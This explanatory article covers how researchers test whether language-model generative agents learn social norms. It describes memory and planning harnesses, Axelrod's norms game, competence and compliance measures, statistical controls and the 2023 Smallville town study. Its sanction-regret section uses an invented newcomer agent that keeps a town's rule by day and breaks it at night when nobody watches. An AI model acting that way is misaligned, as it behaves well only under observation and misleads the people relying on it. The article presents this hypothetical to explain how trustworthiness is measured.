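# Social behaviour in generative agent simulations and the problem of measuring whether agents learn norms

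## Generative agents, norms and conventions

Generative agents are simulated characters whose words and actions come from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Designers add memory and planning to the model. Since 2023, researchers have placed groups of these agents in simulated towns and other shared worlds, where they pass on news, form friendships, organise events and sometimes appear to develop rules of conduct. It is hard to establish whether they learn such rules from one another, because the language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text that reflects human customs. If all the agents in a town greet one another politely, they may have learned to do so there, or they may have done so from the start because their training text is full of polite greetings.

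### From language model to generative agent

A language model predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). To write, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole sequence, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain:

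P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Developers train the model to make these predictions using a very large body of text. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the later stages of training, in which developers show the model prompts paired with good answers and adjust it toward answers that people find socially acceptable. Because of this adjustment alone, a model already tends to behave politely when a simulation starts.

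After training, ordinary use does not change the model's internal numbers. The model can still follow a pattern in its prompt (its input text), which researchers call in-context learning, but the pattern has no effect on later prompts that leave it out. So anything an agent learns during a simulation normally lasts only if other software stores it as text and includes it in later prompts.

That other software is the harness. It writes the prompts, processes the answers, keeps records and runs the loop of observing and acting. In a generative agent the harness keeps a timestamped log of everything the agent has perceived, done and thought. It does not paste the whole log into each prompt. It scores the memories and retrieves the ones that score highest:

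score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × relevance + α₃ × importance

The α's are weights that the designer chooses. At each step the harness collects what the agent can observe, adds the retrieved memories and a short description of the character's name, traits and way of life, and prompts the model for the character's next action. Every few simulated hours it also prompts the model to draw broader conclusions from recent memories and adds them to the log. Suppose a café manager snaps at a barista in the morning. When the manager walks in again that afternoon, the memory scores high on all three terms and enters the prompt, so the model writes the barista as wary, even though the model itself has not changed.

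The character description goes into every prompt, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that a single word in it can alter how an agent acts and plans. A habit that seems to arise in the group may therefore come from a line the experimenter wrote.

A sandbox is an open simulated world in which generative agents act freely, with no single task or fixed measure of success. Researchers who assemble agents into a programming team, for example, can check whether the team finished the program. In a sandbox, they instead observe whatever structure emerges from the agents' encounters. The researchers' choices still shape that structure. In the best-known sandbox, a simulated town from 2023, the agents spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party that a user's prompt had initiated.

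### The older tradition: Axelrod's norms game

Simulated societies are much older than language models. In an agent-based model, a programmer writes simple rules for many agents, lets them interact and looks for patterns in the group. The political scientist Robert Axelrod published an influential example in 1986, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005) later rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty agents repeatedly get a chance to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection may punish it, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. Each agent inherits two numbers, "boldness" and "vengefulness". It defects when its boldness exceeds the chance that a given agent will see it, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After every four rounds, the highest scorers leave extra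 copies of themselves and the lowest leave none, with occasional random mutations.

Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so agents that leave it to others tend to do better. Vengefulness falls, and boldness then rises. To counter this, Axelrod added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who saw a defection and did not punish it. Cooperation took hold in all five runs of 100 generations each.

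Galan and Izquierdo had far more computing power than Axelrod and ran the same model 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but later it usually collapsed. When defections are rare and hard to see, an agent that fails to punish one is rarely punished for it, so vengefulness gradually declines until bold agents do better again. The result also depended on details that had not seemed important. Cutting the payoffs lost by giving and receiving meta-punishment to a tenth made the norm collapse quickly. Raising the reward for defection from 3 to 10 kept the norm in place in nearly every run, because more frequent defections gave meta-punishers more chances to act.

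The model was fragile, but researchers could trace where its norms came from, which was a great advantage. Its agents had no language and no concept of a queue or an apology, so any norm that appeared had to come from the payoffs, the inherited numbers or the rules of reproduction, and a second team could examine the program to find out which. Agents built on language models talk, gossip and negotiate in recognisably human ways, but they have already been trained on text that reflects human customs. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore see "a thin line between emergence and retrieval": when such agents converge on a norm, it may have developed through their interaction, or the models may have reproduced it from their training text.

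### Regularities, conventions and norms

Some behaviours that a group shares are mere regularities, not norms. Everyone sleeps, for example, but not because others do.

Driving on the right in the United States is a convention. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis of conventions in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out clause by clause. A regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Each person must also want everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone does. There must be an alternative that people would have followed just as readily if the others had. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

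In a simple coordination game, two friends want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and do not care which. Each gets 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 if they do not. Either restaurant works equally well, but once they are in the habit of going to Luigi's, neither gains by going to Fabio's alone, so the convention is self-enforcing. Similarly, an American driver who drifts to the left risks a crash even if no one on the road would disapprove.

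With a norm, breaking the rule may well pay, and other people's reactions make up the difference. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, finds a common core in the social sciences' many definitions: a norm concerns behaviour that a group collectively approves or disapproves of and that it enforces by sanctions. Bicchieri's example is a motorcycle club whose members all wear a red bandanna and take offence when one of them turns up without it. A sanction, in this sense, is any response by others that makes a violation costly, from disapproval or silence to ridicule and exclusion. (Bicchieri also counts praise and other rewards as positive sanctions.)

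Bicchieri's own theory adds that whether people prefer to follow a norm depends on how they expect others to behave and on what they believe others think they should do, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild*. "Nobody else pays" is therefore a reasonable excuse for not paying club dues, but no one would accept a similar excuse for murder, because the rule against murder is moral and applies regardless of what others do.

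Philosophers disagree about how conventions relate to norms. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see someone break a convention will see that the person is acting against everyone's preferences and will reproach them for it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replies that this tendency is not enough, because rational agents could keep up one of Lewis's conventions without ever thinking they ought to follow it. She concludes that his definition leaves out something essential to convention. For experiments, it is more useful to distinguish the two, as Lewis's definition allows. A group of agents that settles on a shared word for an object has a convention, but this doesn't show that any of them would object to a different word.

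An observer often cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these is at work. Bicchieri points out that a devout man who would wear a skullcap whatever others did is not following a convention, though he acts just like a neighbour who is. Similarly, in a population where nearly everyone returns favours, people may be following different strategies, some harsh toward those who fail to reciprocate and some mild, but their conduct is identical as long as everyone they deal with reciprocates. To distinguish these cases, an observer has to see what happens when someone deviates or when the others stop.

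### Shared classification and the willingness to punish

Most theories of norms start by asking why people comply. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast start by asking how ordinary members of a group come to punish at all, given that they lose something by doing so, and how they come to punish the same things. If a group solves both problems, self-interested members comply to avoid predictable punishment. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University applies this account to AI agents.

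The basic element of the account is therefore a shared classification of behaviour as punishable or not punishable. A rule or norm results when enough members are willing to act on that classification. Punishment includes mockery, criticism and refusal to cooperate as well as physical or material harm, but it has to come from third parties. A shopkeeper who bars a customer for a personal insult is merely retaliating. If the other shopkeepers on the street also bar the customer, because people there consider such insults out of bounds, they are enforcing a norm.

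In a modern state, much of the shared classification comes from legislatures and courts. Hadfield and Weingast argue that such an authority can coordinate voluntary punishment only if its rulings have qualities such as clarity, generality and stability. But a classification may also be wholly implicit, as it probably was for most of human history, when small bands settled what was acceptable through talk, mockery and criticism. Outsiders can then infer it only from conduct, by noting which tempting actions people reliably avoid and which draw a reaction when somebody tries them.

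Why anyone punishes others when doing so leaves the punisher worse off remains an open question. People may have an innate taste for punishing, the group may demand it (Axelrod's metanorm again), or it may signal continued support for an order that would otherwise collapse. Bicchieri is also wary of overemphasizing sanctions as a motive. People mostly follow norms as default rules, without thinking about the penalty, and a theory in which only the penalty counts cannot explain the influence of what others do. The two accounts disagree about why people comply, but in both, the group's reactions are a large part of what makes a rule a norm.

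In the Knight essay, part of the appeal of the Hadfield-Weingast account is that it assumes nothing specifically human, only agents that rationally pursue their own ends. It is doubtful whether a language model meets even that requirement. The model receives a scolding as more text, which will deter it only if its training or instructions lead it to avoid disapproval.

### Picking up rules that nobody has written down

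Norm pickup occurs when an agent learns a group's norm from how members behave and react, and then acts on it in new situations. Researchers call the underlying skill normative competence, which is roughly the ability to notice sanctions, work out what provoked them and adjust. Competence differs from compliance because an agent may understand a group's rules and still break them, or follow them by luck without having learned them.

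According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), humans tend from a young age to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities, including unwritten ones such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

AI agents increasingly need something similar, because no one can write instructions that cover everything they will meet. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses a test that the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, in which an AI system receives $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to design a product, advertise it, answer complaints and perhaps hire people. Law settles some of these choices, but others, such as which symbols suit a package or how far prices may rise after a natural disaster, depend on what the people concerned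 will tolerate. In another of the essay's cases, a retailer's purchasing agent is told to choose suppliers on price, quality and reputation, but its instructions don't cover what to do when a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election.

A human employee in this position falls back on local norms. Each workplace and online community has its own, within those of the wider society. A joke that is acceptable in one forum can get its author banned from another, and the ban may be the only notice of the rule that a newcomer ever sees. Norms also change over time, so the essay argues that developers cannot load them all into an agent beforehand and that the agent must work them out in each setting. One objection is that prior knowledge is often enough, since an agent that behaved like a courteous office worker everywhere would seldom offend anyone.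 This is true where the norms are familiar, so good conduct in those settings is weak evidence that an agent has learned norms from its surroundings.

### Standing in for people, or testing the agents

Researchers build agent societies for two purposes, which they do not always distinguish. The first is to use agents as stand-ins for people, so that social scientists can simulate a universal basic income or a hurricane when a trial on a real population would be unethical or impossible. The second is to measure what the agents themselves can do, which matters because they will soon work with people and with one another.

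Prior knowledge is useful when agents are meant to stand in for people, but it makes it harder to test whether they learn norms. A simulated barista who already behaves as baristas do is a better stand-in, provided that the behaviour matches data from real cafés. But if the question is whether the agent can learn a café's rules, its prior knowledge could also explain anything it does right.

A classroom exercise in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook shows how easily simulating people can be confused with studying agents. Two simulated baristas with matching personalities work under the same moody manager. For one of them, the designers add a fourth term to the memory score, which favours emotionally charged memories and multiplies the weight of negative ones by 1.5. The change is meant to make the agent more like a person, since psychological studies find that people remember insults longer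 than compliments. However, comparing the two baristas measures how the memory rule affects an agent. If only the altered barista turns gloomy, and the difference holds over several runs, the memory rule is a likely cause. Finding out whether real baristas would react to such a manager in the same way would take data from real baristas.

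## What would show that an agent has learned a group's norm

A language-model agent already knows many human customs from its training, so a test of whether it has learned a group's norm must be one it could not pass with that knowledge alone.

### ε-competence

Gillian Hadfield, with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, proposed a formal standard in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay of March 2026. It has three elements. A classification scheme, C, assigns 0 or 1 to an action in a given situation to mark it as permissible or impermissible. A sanctioning scheme, σ, gives the probabilities of each member's responses to a violation, such as a 70% chance of a frown and a 30% chance of no reaction. The third element, π*, describes how the established members behave, including when they punish. The three form a "sanctioning equilibrium" if no member could do better by changing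 its own behaviour alone.

Hadfield and her co-authors combine the three elements, all unknown to a newcomer, into a single unknown, θ = (C, σ, π*), the normative environment. They treat the newcomer's problem as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step choice. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. "Bayes-adaptive" means that the agent does not know which of several such worlds it is in, so it gives each one a probability and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. The reward includes both material payoffs and expected sanctions, so a scolding lowers the agent's reward and also gives it evidence about θ.

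Now let μ be a probability distribution over the environments that the agent might enter. The agent is ε-competent with respect to μ if its expected value comes within ε of what an agent that knew θ from the start would get:

E[ V(informed agent, θ) − V(newcomer, θ) ] ≤ ε, with θ drawn from μ

Here V is expected total reward, and a smaller ε means greater competence.

An invented example shows how the definition works. Half of all towns require people to walk clockwise round the fountain, and the other half require them to walk anticlockwise. A newcomer passes the fountain 20 times. It earns 1 point for each pass, but loses 3 points to a scolding each time it goes the wrong way. An informed agent earns 20 points. A newcomer that can learn the rule only from its own scoldings has to guess on the first pass. It guesses wrong half the time, so it loses 1.5 points on average, and no strategy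 can bring ε below that. Hadfield and her co-authors make the more general point that ε has a lower bound if an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it. A newcomer that can watch other people first need not lose anything. An agent that always walks clockwise loses nothing in half the towns and 60 points in the others, or 30 on average.

That stubborn agent would have a perfect record if observed only in a clockwise town, which is why the definition averages over environments. The choice of μ matters just as much. If 99 towns in 100 had the clockwise rule, the stubborn agent would lose only 0.6 points on average without learning anything. A useful test therefore draws its rules from a distribution in which an agent does badly if it keeps its old habits. However, Hadfield and her co-authors suspect that human norms share enough structure, including dense sets of rules and recognisable institutions,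 to make high competence achievable. An agent might therefore do better in a real community than on a test that removes that structure.

### Sanction regret

Because ε-competence concerns costs and benefits, an agent can achieve it while breaking rules wherever nobody is looking. Compliance means keeping to the group's classification even when a violation would probably go unpunished. The essay measures it by sanction regret, the number of impermissible actions the agent takes beyond those that occur under π*, with later actions discounted. If C is 1 for an impermissible action, the definition comes to:

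SR = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] under the newcomer's policy − E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] under π*

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t.

Suppose that 10 of the newcomer's 20 passes round the fountain happen at night, when the square is empty, and that neither direction is shorter. The newcomer has worked out that the town requires clockwise walking, but it walks clockwise only by day and goes anticlockwise at night. Nobody scolds it, so it earns as much as an informed agent, but it breaks the rule 10 times when an established resident would not. Ignoring the discount, its sanction regret is 10. Hadfield and her co-authors call a competent agent effective and a compliant one trustworthy. They compare low sanction regret to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the fair-minded observer whom people imagine judging their conduct. Someone guided by that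 observer tries not to deserve blame, even when nobody is there to blame them.

Sanction regret compares the newcomer with π* rather than with a perfect record. If the residents ignored the rule at night, a newcomer that did the same would have no sanction regret.

Neither measure shows how an agent came to behave as it does. The stubborn clockwise walker has no sanction regret in a clockwise town. A newcomer that copies everything its neighbours do, including habits that nobody enforces, may come close to ε = 0 in every town as long as copying has little downside. To show that an agent learned a norm, researchers also have to rule out other explanations for its behaviour.

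### Six rival explanations

Sociologists have long struggled to tell whether people influence their friends or behave like them for other reasons. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after Joey because Joey's example inspired him. They might also have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and both jump because they are thrill-seekers. Or they might both jump because the bridge is collapsing. Restraining Joey will tend to keep Ian from jumping if Joey's example influences him, but will make no difference in the other two cases.

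Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone cannot, in general, separate influence from a shared trait that nobody has recorded, even when we know who acted first. Suppose Joey jumps off a bridge on Monday. His jump is evidence about his temperament, and because friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence about whether his friend Ian will jump on Tuesday. Monday's jump therefore predicts Tuesday's even if Joey has no influence on Ian. The problem remains if we control for Ian's past behaviour, add a third friend, or assume that all the relationships between variables are linear. It is worse in simulated towns, because agents that run on the same model share nearly everything that could count as a temperament, whether or not they are friends.

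At least six explanations compete with norm learning when a group of agents shares a pattern. The most familiar is prior knowledge. Agents may whisper in the library because their model's training text often describes libraries as quiet. Prior knowledge can also include social science. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that models which settle on a shared word may be replaying what they know about coordination games. The researchers who ran the experiments reject that explanation of their results in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025).

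The prompt may also state or imply the rule. If every agent's prompt describes the library as "a peaceful place", all the agents may whisper there without having learned to do so from one another. This rival explanation is the easiest to check because prompts, unlike training text, are short enough to read, provided that the researchers publish them.

An arbitrary rule protects a test against prior knowledge, but copies of one model may still share a bias that corresponds to no human custom. For example, people have no widespread etiquette about which way to walk round a fountain, but a model that has to choose may favour "clockwise", perhaps only because the word is more common than "anticlockwise". All 25 copies will then tend to favour it together. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 simulation studies. Most checked whether the agents' average behaviour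 matched that of people. Fewer checked how much behaviour varied, and those that did typically found less diversity among the agents than among people.

Sometimes agents influence one another's behaviour by passing on a fact rather than a norm. Suppose one resident finds the west side of the fountain flooded and tells the neighbours, and by evening everyone is taking the dry way round. The town still has no rule about which way to walk. This would show if somebody took the flooded side, because the neighbours would warn them about wet shoes but not reproach them. Once the water drained, the pattern would probably fade.

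A pattern can also arise without agents influencing one another, because each agent gains from it individually. Bicchieri points out in *Norms in the Wild* that people put up umbrellas when it rains, whatever their neighbours do. In the simulated town, clockwise may be the shorter way from most front doors to the café.

(A norm can also be in force where no pattern of following it is visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would have seen hardly any sharing, but the norm of sharing explained why they hunted alone.)

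Imitation is the hardest alternative explanation to distinguish from learning, because an imitator also takes its behaviour from the group. A newcomer might follow the norm of walking clockwise and pick up the residents' habit of humming only because it copies whatever everyone else does. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) designed part of the newcomer test in *Reading the Room* to detect this kind of imitation. An agent that has learned the norm will have noticed which behaviour draws a reaction when somebody omits it, and it can stop humming if humming becomes a nuisance.

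Several of these explanations can be true at once. An agent may whisper partly because of prior knowledge and partly because someone frowned at it, and researchers then need to know how much the frown affected its behaviour.

### An invented town in numbers

In another invented case, 24 of the 25 agents in a single town whisper in the library. How strongly this favours one explanation over another is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds one gave the first explanation against the second before the observation by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards.

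Suppose the agents would whisper this much with probability 0.95 if they had learned a local norm, and with the same probability if they only had prior knowledge of libraries. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so anyone who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing the town should still think so afterwards.

Now suppose that 24 of the 25 agents walk clockwise round the fountain. The probability of this pattern is again 0.95 if the agents learned the norm, but much lower, say 0.05, if they relied on prior knowledge, which gives them little reason to choose clockwise. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Someone who started at even odds should be 95% confident in learning over prior knowledge. A sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 9 should move to 19 to 9, or about 68%.

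The likelihood ratio of 19, however, compares learning only with prior knowledge. A line in the prompt about walking clockwise would also produce the pattern with a probability of about 0.95, so the ratio between learning and that explanation is about 1. If learning, prior knowledge and a line in the prompt all start out equally likely, seeing 24 clockwise walkers raises the probability of learning from 33% to only 49%. The evidence is weaker still if the agents share a bias from the underlying model. If there is an even chance that this bias would send the whole town clockwise without any learning, the probability of the pattern under prior knowledge rises from 0.05 to 0.50, and the ratio falls from 19 to 1.9.

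The 25 agents have been watching and talking to one another all day, so their choices are not 25 separate pieces of evidence. If the first few had gone the other way by chance, the rest might have followed them. Multiplying the agents' likelihood ratios as if their choices were independent would therefore overstate the evidence. If every clockwise walker favoured learning by 19 to 1 and the one exception counted against it by the same factor, the combined ratio would be 19²³, or about 3 × 10²⁹.

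Medical statisticians have a standard correction for this, because they often assign treatments to whole clinics or classrooms. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* sets out the formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of individuals in a group, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike members of the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than members of different groups and 1 if each group is completely uniform. Dividing the number of individuals by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, the correction also works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as walking clockwise or not, when the groups are of equal size.

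If the correlation within the invented town is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.8 = 20.2, and the 25 agents amount to 25 / 20.2, or about 1.2 independent observations. Adding residents hardly helps, since a town of 1,000 would provide only about 1.25, the limit for a town of any size. Ten separate towns of 25 would provide about 12.

A correlation of 0.8 is far above the 0.01 to 0.10 typical of clinical sites and teaching programmes. But if norms form, the correlation should be high, because a norm makes the members of a town alike and may leave different towns with different customs. A researcher with only one run cannot estimate the correlation, because the estimate depends on how much towns differ from one another.

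*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing that researchers can randomly assign to a different treatment. If they treat a rat and take two blood samples from it, the rat is still one unit. When researchers assign a rule to a whole town, the town is the unit, so they need many runs. Some simulation researchers have begun to work this way. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs and reports on 30 independent runs of one simulated forum, identical except for their random seeds. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the unit of analysis is a combination of model, topic and seed, and every combination runs both with the agents in contact and with each agent alone. The solo runs matter because agents that agree before they meet cannot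 have learned to agree from one another.

### Four controls

Shalizi and Thomas remark that researchers usually can't make one person do something to see whether another person does it too. With simulated agents, researchers can run this test, and repeat it as many times as they can run the simulation.

The most powerful control is to assign opposite rules to towns at random. A coin toss decides whether a town's established residents walk clockwise or anticlockwise round the fountain, and they scold anyone who goes the other way. The model, the map and the newcomers' prompts are the same in every town, and nobody tells the newcomers the rule. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that 80% of newcomers walk clockwise in the clockwise towns and 55% walk clockwise in the anticlockwise towns. The effect of the local rule is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points. A researcher who ran only clockwise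 towns would have reported 80% compliance, although more than half of the newcomers would have walked clockwise under the opposite rule. One simple reading is that a quarter of the newcomers follow whatever the local rule is, and the rest ignore it and walk clockwise 73% of the time.

Prior knowledge, shared bias, individual payoff and the newcomers' instructions are the same in both kinds of town, so the subtraction removes their effects. It does not remove the effect of imitation, since newcomers who copy blindly will also behave differently from town to town. Factual information can also leave a difference, for example if the residents of one town tell newcomers that the other path is blocked.

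The number of towns needed depends on the correlation within towns. With one town of each kind and 25 newcomers in each, a researcher who treated all 50 newcomers as independent would find that the 25-point difference was almost two standard errors, about the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the correlation is 0.8, reaching that level takes about 21 towns of each kind, or 1,050 newcomers. With only one newcomer in each town, the correlation no longer matters, and 26 towns of each kind, or 52 newcomers, are enough. This is a good reason to test one newcomer at a time among background agents whose behaviour the experimenters have fixed.

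A decoy behaviour helps distinguish learning a norm from imitation. Every established resident tips a hat on reaching the fountain, but nobody reacts when someone fails to. A newcomer that copies indiscriminately will walk the right way and tip its hat, while one that attends to enforcement can skip the hat-tipping. For a fair comparison, the decoy should be as common and as visible as the norm, and in half of the towns the residents should enforce hat-tipping and leave the direction free. Somebody also has to break the norm in front of the newcomer occasionally, because if everybody always does both things, the newcomer can't tell the norm from the habit.

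Tipping a hat is a weak decoy because it has almost no downside. A newcomer that has understood the rule perfectly might do it anyway, to be safe. Wynn and colleagues therefore also use decoys that have a substantial downside for a newcomer that copies them.

To rule out the possibility that a newcomer has only learned a fact, experimenters can test the newcomer in a new setting where the same norm applies. Suppose the town has a second fountain, in the park, that the newcomer has never visited. A newcomer who has learned only that the west side of the first fountain is flooded has no reason to go clockwise round this one, while one who has learned the town's rule about fountains does. The anticlockwise route should be open, so that the newcomer cannot infer the rule from the map, and shorter, so that following the norm lowers the newcomer's individual payoff. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues,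 2026) builds both conditions into its newcomer test and prevents the newcomer from revising its beliefs about the norm once the test begins.

The result also depends on who else is in the park. If residents are walking round the fountain, the newcomer can copy them. If the park is empty, a newcomer that knows the rule may ignore it because nobody will object, and the experimenters will have measured compliance instead of competence. Having residents stay seated on the benches avoids both problems, because they can object but give the newcomer no route to copy.

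The stated-norm control, in which newcomers are told the rule, tests the possibility that a newcomer who fails has worked out the rule but could not or would not follow it. It does not rule out any of the six rival explanations of success. In the invented towns, 80% of newcomers keep the clockwise rule and 45% keep the anticlockwise one, an average of 62.5%. Agents that learned nothing would average 50% whatever their bias, because each direction is right in half of the towns. If newcomers who are told the rule keep it 95% of the time, those left to find it out have gained 12.5 of the 45 points between learning nothing and being told, or a little over a quarter. If newcomers who are told the rule keep it only 65% of the time, the difficulty is almost entirely in following it, perhaps because they lose track of which way they are walking.

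## The simulated town of 2023 and its Valentine's Day party

The best-known sandbox is Smallville, a town of 25 generative agents that Park, Morris and colleagues at Stanford and Google built for *Generative Agents* (2023). They wanted characters believable enough to populate a game, or to let designers try out an online community before real people join it. They did not set out to measure whether agents learn norms, and their study has none of the controls needed to do so. But it matters what the numbers from the town's Valentine's Day party are evidence of, because Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, calls them the most cited in the field.

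### How the agents remember and plan

The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. The model could not process an agent's whole history at once, and summaries of that history produced bland answers. Much of the architecture therefore exists to select relevant memories for the model. For example, an interviewer asked the café owner, Isabella Rodriguez, what she was passionate about. She talked about event collaborations and cleanliness when the model worked from a summary, but mentioned making people feel welcome and planning the party when it worked from relevant memories.

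Park and colleagues call each agent's timestamped log the memory stream. Its entries are short sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty", and the harness also records when it last retrieved each one. The harness logs whatever comes within a set distance of the agent, including what other agents are doing.

The three retrieval scores (recency, relevance and importance) have equal weight in Smallville, and the harness first rescales each to run from 0 to 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the last retrieval, so a memory not retrieved for a day keeps about 89% (0.995²⁴) of its recency score before rescaling. For relevance, the harness compares embeddings of the memory and the current situation, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory forms.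 It gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. How much a scolding would affect an agent's later decisions therefore depends partly on what the model learned in training about which events matter to people.

An agent reflects when the importance ratings of its recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The harness shows the model the agent's 100 latest memories and asks for the three most salient questions that can be answered from them. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and asks the model for insights, with the numbers of the entries that support them. The harness adds the insights to the log, where later reflections can build on them. When an interviewer asked Klaus Mueller, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, the version without reflection chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour whom he often passed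 but hardly knew. With reflection, he chose Maria Lopez, who shared his interest in research.

Planning keeps an agent's day coherent. If the model only picked a suitable action for each moment, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1. So the harness prompts the model to outline the day in five to eight parts, then to break the outline into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. As the day goes on, the harness gives the model new observations and prompts it to choose whether the agent should keep to the plan or react. If the reaction is to talk to someone, the model writes the conversation one line at a time, using each speaker's memories of the other.

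The harness also has to turn a sentence such as "Eddy is taking a short walk" into movement on a map. It stores the town as a tree in which buildings contain rooms and rooms contain objects. Each agent has its own copy of part of this tree, which may be out of date. The harness lists the places in that copy by name and asks the model which one suits the planned action, then does the same for the rooms inside the chosen place. Because the model cannot see the town, it chooses largely by name.

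### What the residents started with

Smallville has houses, a college with a dorm, a park, a café, a bar and some shops. Before the simulation began, the researchers wrote a paragraph about each agent's work and relationships, which the harness split at the semicolons into the agent's first memories. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy and loves to help people. He lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. He thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind, and he knows of two other neighbours but has not met them.

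The researchers also gave some agents storylines. Isabella intended to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February, Maria had a secret crush on Klaus, and Sam was running for mayor. At the start, only Isabella knew about the party and only Sam knew about his candidacy. The agents then interacted for two simulated days without further intervention. The simulation took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

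### Believable answers

In the first of two evaluations, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of the two days, asking 25 questions about their identities, memories, plans, reactions to events and reflections on other residents. They put the same questions to three reduced versions of each agent: one without reflection, one without reflection or planning, and one without access to the memory stream. Crowdworkers also answered the questions in character after watching a replay of the agent's life.

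One hundred other people then watched a replay and, for one question from each category, ranked the five answers by how believable they were. The full architecture ranked highest. The human role-players and the agents without any memory stream ranked lowest, and the difference between those two was the only one that was not statistically significant. The role-players were crowdworkers impersonating strangers after watching a recording, and Park and colleagues warn that they do not represent the best that humans could do, so the ranking is little evidence that the agents were more human than people.

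The paper reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the full agents and those without a memory stream. These standard deviations come from TrueSkill, a rating system for game players, and express uncertainty about a competitor's rating, which shrinks as more comparisons come in. The gap is therefore not eight times the usual variation between answers, which would be enormous by the standards of psychology. The rankings themselves are good evidence that memory, planning and reflection each made the agents more believable.

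An agent judged on believability, however, gets full credit for what its language model already knew. That prior knowledge sometimes appeared by accident. When an interviewer asked Yuriko Yamamoto about her neighbour Adam Smith, she described him as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, argue that a believable simulation shows only that a system can produce a behaviour, not how the system or people produce it. In an example they take from the philosopher Carl Craver, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply, but most humans do not multiply that way. They also find that early papers on language-model societies often treat evidence about individual agents as if it supported claims about the group. Park and colleagues, however, measured the group separately in their second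 evaluation.

### Who heard, and who came

At the end of the two days, the researchers asked all 25 agents whether they knew of the party and who was running for mayor. When an agent said yes, they searched its memory stream for the conversation in which it had heard the news, and they found that none of the agents had made it up. Sam's candidacy had gone from one agent to eight, or 32% of the town. News of the party had reached 12 agents besides Isabella, so 13 of the 25 knew about it. (One version of the paper gives the total as 12, apparently leaving Isabella out.)

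They also asked each agent, at the start and again at the end, whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a relationship when both members of a pair did. The measure is network density, the share of possible pairs that are connected:

η = 2|E| / (|V| × (|V| − 1))

Here |V| is the number of agents and |E| the number of connected pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74. With 25 agents there are 300 possible pairs, so about 50 pairs knew of each other at the start and about 222 at the end. "Relationship" is a loose term here, since two agents who had only introduced themselves in the park would count. Six of the 453 answers about other agents, or 1.3%, were hallucinations.

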